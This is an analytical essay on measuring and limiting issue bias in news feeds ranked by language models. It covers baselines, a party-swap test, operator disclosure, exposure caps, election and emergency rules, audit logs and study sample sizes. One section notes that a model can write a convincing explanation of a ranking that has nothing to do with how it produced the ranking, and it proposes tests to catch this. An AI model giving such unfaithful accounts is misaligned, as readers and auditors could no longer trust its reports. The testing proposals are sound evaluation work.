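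Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview that Reuters reported (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code is mainly about keeping people in control, which matters for feeds because someone has to be able to correct a bad ranking. But even a model that accepts every correction needs an initial ranking of issues.

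### Why every ranking needs a baseline

A model cannot follow a rule such as "Do not favor any issue", because some post has to come first, and even a random order favors whichever issue people post about most. Ghasemian and colleagues likewise concluded from their experiment with YouTube suggestions that writing a prompt is a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that engagement ranking also tends to promote certain values, namely short-term, individual ones such as enjoyment and novelty, though its designers may think of it as free of values.

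A feed favors crime, then, if it shows more crime than some baseline. The table gives invented figures for the share of exposure each issue would get under four possible baselines in one city in one week.

| Baseline | Crime | School budget | Fire station | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of items available | 30% | 10% | 2% | 58% |
| What residents say matters | 15% | 25% | 0% | 60% |
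| What editors judge important | 10% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| What one user asks for ("mostly school news") | 5% | 70% | 0% | 25% |

If crime makes up 20% of the feed, its share is 10 points below the first baseline and 10 points above the third. Two auditors who agree on all the figures could therefore disagree about whether the feed shows too much crime or too little, because they use different baselines.

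### Four baselines

The mix of available items is a useful baseline because a researcher can measure it without deciding what is important. Comparing a feed with the posts it was drawn from shows how the ranker changed the mix. But repetition can distort the baseline. If ten websites copy one report of a burglary, crime's share of the available items goes up, and the Pravda network could raise the share of its chosen subjects in the same way. An operator can remove the copies, though someone still has to decide which sources count. The baseline also fails if an engagement ranker has already picked the candidates, because they then favor subjects that draw engagement.

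Following what the public says matters would give people a say in a decision that a company otherwise makes for them, and pollsters already ask the question regularly. The trouble is that the feed influences the polls. In Bryanov's experiment, giving an issue a quarter of the headlines raised the share of people who named it by about 6 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a point for each point of coverage. Suppose the same rate holds for a feed, and a run of burglaries raises the share of residents who name crime from 20% to 26%. An operator who follows the polls gives crime 6 more points of exposure. That adds 1.5 points to the next poll, which leads the operator to add another 1.5 points of exposure, and so on. The total rise settles at

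6 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 8 points

A third more people have become worried than would have from the burglaries alone. Polls are also useless for new problems, since nobody names a chemical in the tap water before hearing about it. An operator would also have to choose which version of the poll question to use, and the share of people who name the environment can be 1% or 25% depending on the version.

Unlike polls, editors and experts can judge a story on the day it appears and explain their judgment. A reporter who has read the laboratory's results, for example, can put the water story first that day and say why. But editors copy one another, and they may share blind spots because they have similar jobs and live in similar places. Experts tend to know one field well and may overrate its importance. A panel of residents with time to read the evidence would broaden the group, at some cost. Telling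 a language model to "think like an experienced editor" produces the model's idea of what editors think, so it doesn't supply this baseline.

One reason to follow the user's own request is respect. In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. People also want different things for good reasons. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted no unreliable posts, while others wanted to see them so they could talk to friends and family who believed them. But a resident can't ask for news of a closure she has never heard of, and the model still needs one of the other three baselines to answer a vague request such as "what matters in my city".

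Each baseline suits a different purpose. A specific request from the user should decide most of her feed. When the request is vague, the mix of available items, with duplicates removed, is the best reference for measuring how much the model skews the feed. Editors or a residents' panel could choose a few clearly labeled stories of public importance. Polls are better as an occasional check for neglected issues than as a target, because the feed can influence which issues people tell pollsters are important. This division of roles is a synthesis of the evidence, and none of the three developers has adopted it.

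### Seven candidate rules

The rules below differ in how much support they have in published documents and research.

| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Keep personal relevance apart from public importance | Synthesis |
| Pass a swap test | Synthesis, adapting a method that Ghasemian and colleagues used |
| Limit what an operator may order | OpenAI's rule on hidden agendas, extended here from viewpoints to issues |
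| Explain prominence on request | OpenAI's general aim of transparency; the test is a synthesis |
| Cap shifts across all users | Synthesis; Anthropic's concern about scale supplies a reason |
| Treat elections and emergencies separately | Synthesis; X has a rule for one election |
| Keep logs for auditors | Synthesis, prompted by the unexplained edits to Grok's instructions |

A model can follow only some of these instructions by itself. It processes one feed at a time, so it can't detect whether crime has become more prominent across a million others. The operator has to enforce the cap and keep the logs with ordinary software.

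### Relevant to one reader, important to everyone

A reader can easily mistake a personalized list for a judgment about what matters to everyone. The model should therefore score each post twice, once for that reader and once for the public, and the app should show the results under separate labels such as "For you" and "For the city".

A researcher can test the rule by giving the model the same forty posts with each of a hundred invented reading histories. The personal order should change with the history, but the public order should vary no more than it does across repeated runs with a single history. If a history full of crime stories moves the burglary post up the public list, the model has mixed the two scores.

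Labels don't make anyone read the second list, though. A resident who reads only "For you" and never opens "For the city" would be more likely to learn about the fire station if the app mixed the two lists. An operator could address this by placing two or three separately labeled public stories in the personal feed and then counting how many people read them.

### Swapping the party labels

In a swap test, a researcher takes a post such as "Democratic mayor under investigation over building contracts", changes "Democratic" to "Republican", and has the model rank each version against the same set of other posts. If the model treats the parties alike, the two versions should get about the same rank on average. Ghasemian and colleagues used a related method, varying the topic and the political side of videos separately.

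A single pair says little, because models don't always return the same order twice. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, with the usual significance test, is

pairs = 7.84 × *s*² ÷ *d*²

where *s* is how much the gap typically varies from pair to pair (its standard deviation) and *d* is the smallest average gap worth finding. If *s* is 8 places and *d* is 1 place, the researcher needs about 500 pairs. That is cheap for a model and would be exhausting for human editors.

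Swapping the party named in a post sometimes changes how newsworthy the post is. A Republican calling for stricter gun laws is more newsworthy than a Democrat doing so, because people expect it less. A sensible ranker would therefore treat the two posts differently, so the researcher has to choose subjects on which either party could plausibly appear.

A more serious weakness is that a model could pass the swap test perfectly and still help one party. If it always ranks immigration above healthcare, swapping the party labels within each story changes nothing, but the party that voters trust more on immigration may gain. Detecting a tilt toward an issue requires comparing that issue's share of exposure with a baseline. The swap test also works for companies. Replacing Anthropic with a competitor in a story about a lawsuit would help answer a version of Shany's question for rankings.

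### What an operator may order

An app for anglers may leave out politics, and a newspaper may campaign on climate change for a year. Readers can take these choices into account if they know about them. The problem is an app that offers "all the news from your city" but secretly tells its model to prefer violent crime. OpenAI already lets developers set content preferences and give the model specialized roles, but it does not let them present the model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's description of the earlier version of OpenAI's rules. If this rule were extended to issues, operators could favor any issue as long as they disclosed it.

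Publishers could reasonably object that newspapers don't have to print their editors' internal memos. If a developer enforced the rule on every app that used its model, it would be supervising much of the press, and it could decide what counts as hidden emphasis. The rule should therefore require only a general statement that readers can find, such as "We give extra space to climate", and should not let the developer judge whether the emphasis is wise.

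In a fair test, the researcher gives the model the secret instruction about violent crime in two apps, one that claims to cover everything and one that openly describes itself as a crime digest, and checks whether crime moves up in each. The model should ignore or report the instruction in the first app and follow it in the second, because a model that refuses in both is useless to honest publishers.

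Operators can also get around the rule with a proxy. "Prefer stories that quote the police" doesn't mention crime, but it would have much the same effect as asking for more crime stories. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has added a note that its models shouldn't bypass restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, but that covers the model's conduct, not the operator's. To catch a proxy, the developer would have to check which issues gained exposure as well as how the instruction was worded.

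### Why is this post first?

A resident who sees the burglary at the top should be able to ask why and get an answer specific enough to check. She can work out what to change if she wants something else from "You asked for news about your neighborhood, and this happened two streets away this morning," but not from "This may interest you."

A language model can write a convincing explanation for a ranking that has nothing to do with how it produced the ranking. Researchers can check for this by changing the fact cited in the explanation. If the model's explanation for ranking the fire station post first is that "the council votes tomorrow", they can change the date to next month and have the model rank the posts again. If the post stays first, the date probably wasn't the reason, or had too little influence to change the ranking. Repeating this for several hundred posts gives the fraction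 of explanations that pass the test, and an operator could publish that figure next to the feature.

Explanations of this kind work only for posts that people can see, because readers can't tap on a missing story to ask why it isn't there. An app could partly make up for this with a page that lists issues it ranked low that day, though few people would probably read it.

### A limit on the total shift

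A shift too small for any one reader to notice could still matter across a country. A cap on such shifts would require the operator to calculate each issue's average share of exposure across all feeds every day and compare it with that day's baseline. If the gap exceeded a limit, say 2 percentage points, a named employee would have to either approve it and record a reason or change the instruction.

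Suppose 80% of users have the default feed and the rest have written their own requests. Crime makes up 20% of the available items, 25% of the default feed, and 20% of the other feeds on average. The average over everyone is then

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 20% = 24%

This is 4 points above the baseline. To get within the cap, the operator would have to reduce the default feed's tilt from 5 points to 2.5. The calculation assumes everyone reads the same amount. If default users read more, the operator should weight their feeds accordingly.

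A cap measured against last month's feed would suppress real news, since a war or a flood should push other issues aside. Measuring it against the same day's items avoids most of this, because the supply of stories changes too. But if journalists have neglected the city's decaying water pipes, the cap discourages giving the pipes more prominence. Exceeding the cap should therefore trigger a review rather than an automatic cut. The 2-point figure is arbitrary, and nobody yet has the evidence to set it well.

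Operators can test the cap before they rely on it. They can add a sentence to the prompt that favors one issue, run the system on saved posts from an earlier month, and count how many days of posts it processes before the alarm goes off. They should also run it with the original prompt and count the false alarms.

### Elections and emergencies

Most mistakes in a feed can be corrected a week later, but one made in the last days of a campaign can't wait that long. As a precaution, the operator could freeze the ranking instruction for the final month, except for repairs that it records and explains. X already treats some posts about Brazil's 2026 elections differently because of Brazilian law, so separate rules for elections are practical. A freeze would preserve any existing tilt, so the operator should run the swap test and measure exposure by issue shortly beforehand, while there is still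 time to act. A later test is to compare the frozen feed with the items available each day throughout the campaign.

An emergency warning should override both the reader's request and the cap. If a river is about to flood, every resident in its path should see the warning first, including those who asked only for football news.

An emergency override lets whoever can declare an emergency take over everyone's feed, and governments have sometimes used the word "emergency" loosely. Misuse would be less likely if only a public warning service could trigger the override, if it covered safety instructions but not commentary or politics, and if it ended after a day unless the service renewed it. An operator could test it on data from past floods and false alarms, measuring how many minutes the warning took to reach the top of the feed and how many hours it stayed there after the danger had passed.

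### Logs that an auditor can use

xAI's account of the edits to Grok's prompt left the public depending on the company's word about who had changed what. A log would record each version of the instruction, the person who edited it, the model in use, the posts the model could choose from, and the order it returned. Saving only the final feed isn't enough, because an auditor couldn't tell whether a missing story ranked last or never reached the model.

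Such logs would reveal a lot about what individuals read. An operator can reduce the privacy risk by removing names, keeping full records for only a small random sample of feeds, and storing daily totals by issue for the rest. An unusual feed may still identify someone even without a name, so outside auditors should work with the records on the operator's own systems and take away only totals.

To test a log, one team can make a small change to the instruction on a date it doesn't disclose. A second team, using only the log, then tries to find the change and identify when it happened, who made it and which issue it made more prominent. If the second team fails, a real auditor probably would too.

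### A sample instruction

The parts that a model can carry out fit into a short instruction. An operator of the city news app might write:

> Rank these posts twice. In the first list, follow what this reader has asked for. In the second, ignore the reader's history and put first the posts that residents most need in order to stay safe or take part in a public decision. Count several posts about one event as one. Do not move a post up or down because of the party or company it concerns. Put official safety warnings for this area first in both lists. For the top five posts in each list, give the main reason for each post's rank in one sentence.

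Even this instruction isn't neutral, because the phrase "to take part in a public decision" favors the council's vote on the fire station over a slow rise in rents that no one is voting on. An operator who disagrees can change the phrase, and should then run the tests again. If the operator publishes the instruction, readers can see what the operator chose.

### How many people would a test need?

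A researcher can have a model rank forty posts a thousand times in an afternoon, but finding out whether a ranking changes what people think important takes far longer and needs a randomized experiment. Half the participants would see posts ranked under the old instruction and half under the new one. The outcome would be their answers to the most-important-problem question, as in the experiment proposed for chatbots. Before they start, the researchers should name the issue they expect the new instruction to affect, because with ten issues, the share of people naming one of them may well shift by chance.

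The number of people needed in each group is approximately

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share who would name the issue anyway, and *d* is the change the researchers want to detect. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 20% of people would name crime anyway, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16.

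| Change in the share naming crime | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 1,000 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,300 |
| 20% to 20.5% | 100,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number because it uses the 20% figure for both groups. Using the higher share for the second group gives about 1,100 people for the first row and 6,500 for the second.

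Real experiments need more people because some participants ignore their assigned feed and others drop out. If 15% ignored their feed, a 2-point effect would shrink to an average of 1.7 points, and each group would need about 8,700 people. If a fifth of recruits also dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 10,900 per group. They could reduce these numbers by asking the same question before the experiment and adjusting for the answers. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.5, this would cut the numbers by a quarter.

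By this standard, existing experiments are small. The part of Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment that found a shift in priorities had 1,206 people. With two equal groups and a yes-or-no question, a study of that size could reliably detect a change of about 6.5 percentage points, but not one of 2. They scored people's top three priorities instead, so their measure isn't directly comparable.

At the rate in Bryanov's experiment, 2 extra points of exposure, the most the cap would allow, would raise the share of people naming an issue by about half a point. Detecting that would take some 200,000 people in total (last row of the table). The rate comes from one short experiment and could be quite wrong for a feed that people use every day. But if it is anywhere near right, no university could afford to check by survey whether a 2-point cap is strict enough. Researchers would have to enforce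 the cap by measuring feeds, and use larger, deliberate changes in exposure to learn how people respond.

Assigning individuals to feeds also misses effects that spread through conversation and the local press. To capture those, researchers could assign whole cities. People in the same city tend to give similar answers, so each additional person there adds less information. With 100 participants per city and a correlation of 0.01 between the answers of two people in the same city, the required number roughly doubles:

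6,300 × (1 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 12,500 people per group

That comes to 125 cities in each group. A large platform could do this by changing the instruction city by city and adding one survey question to the feed. Outside researchers would need the platform's cooperation.
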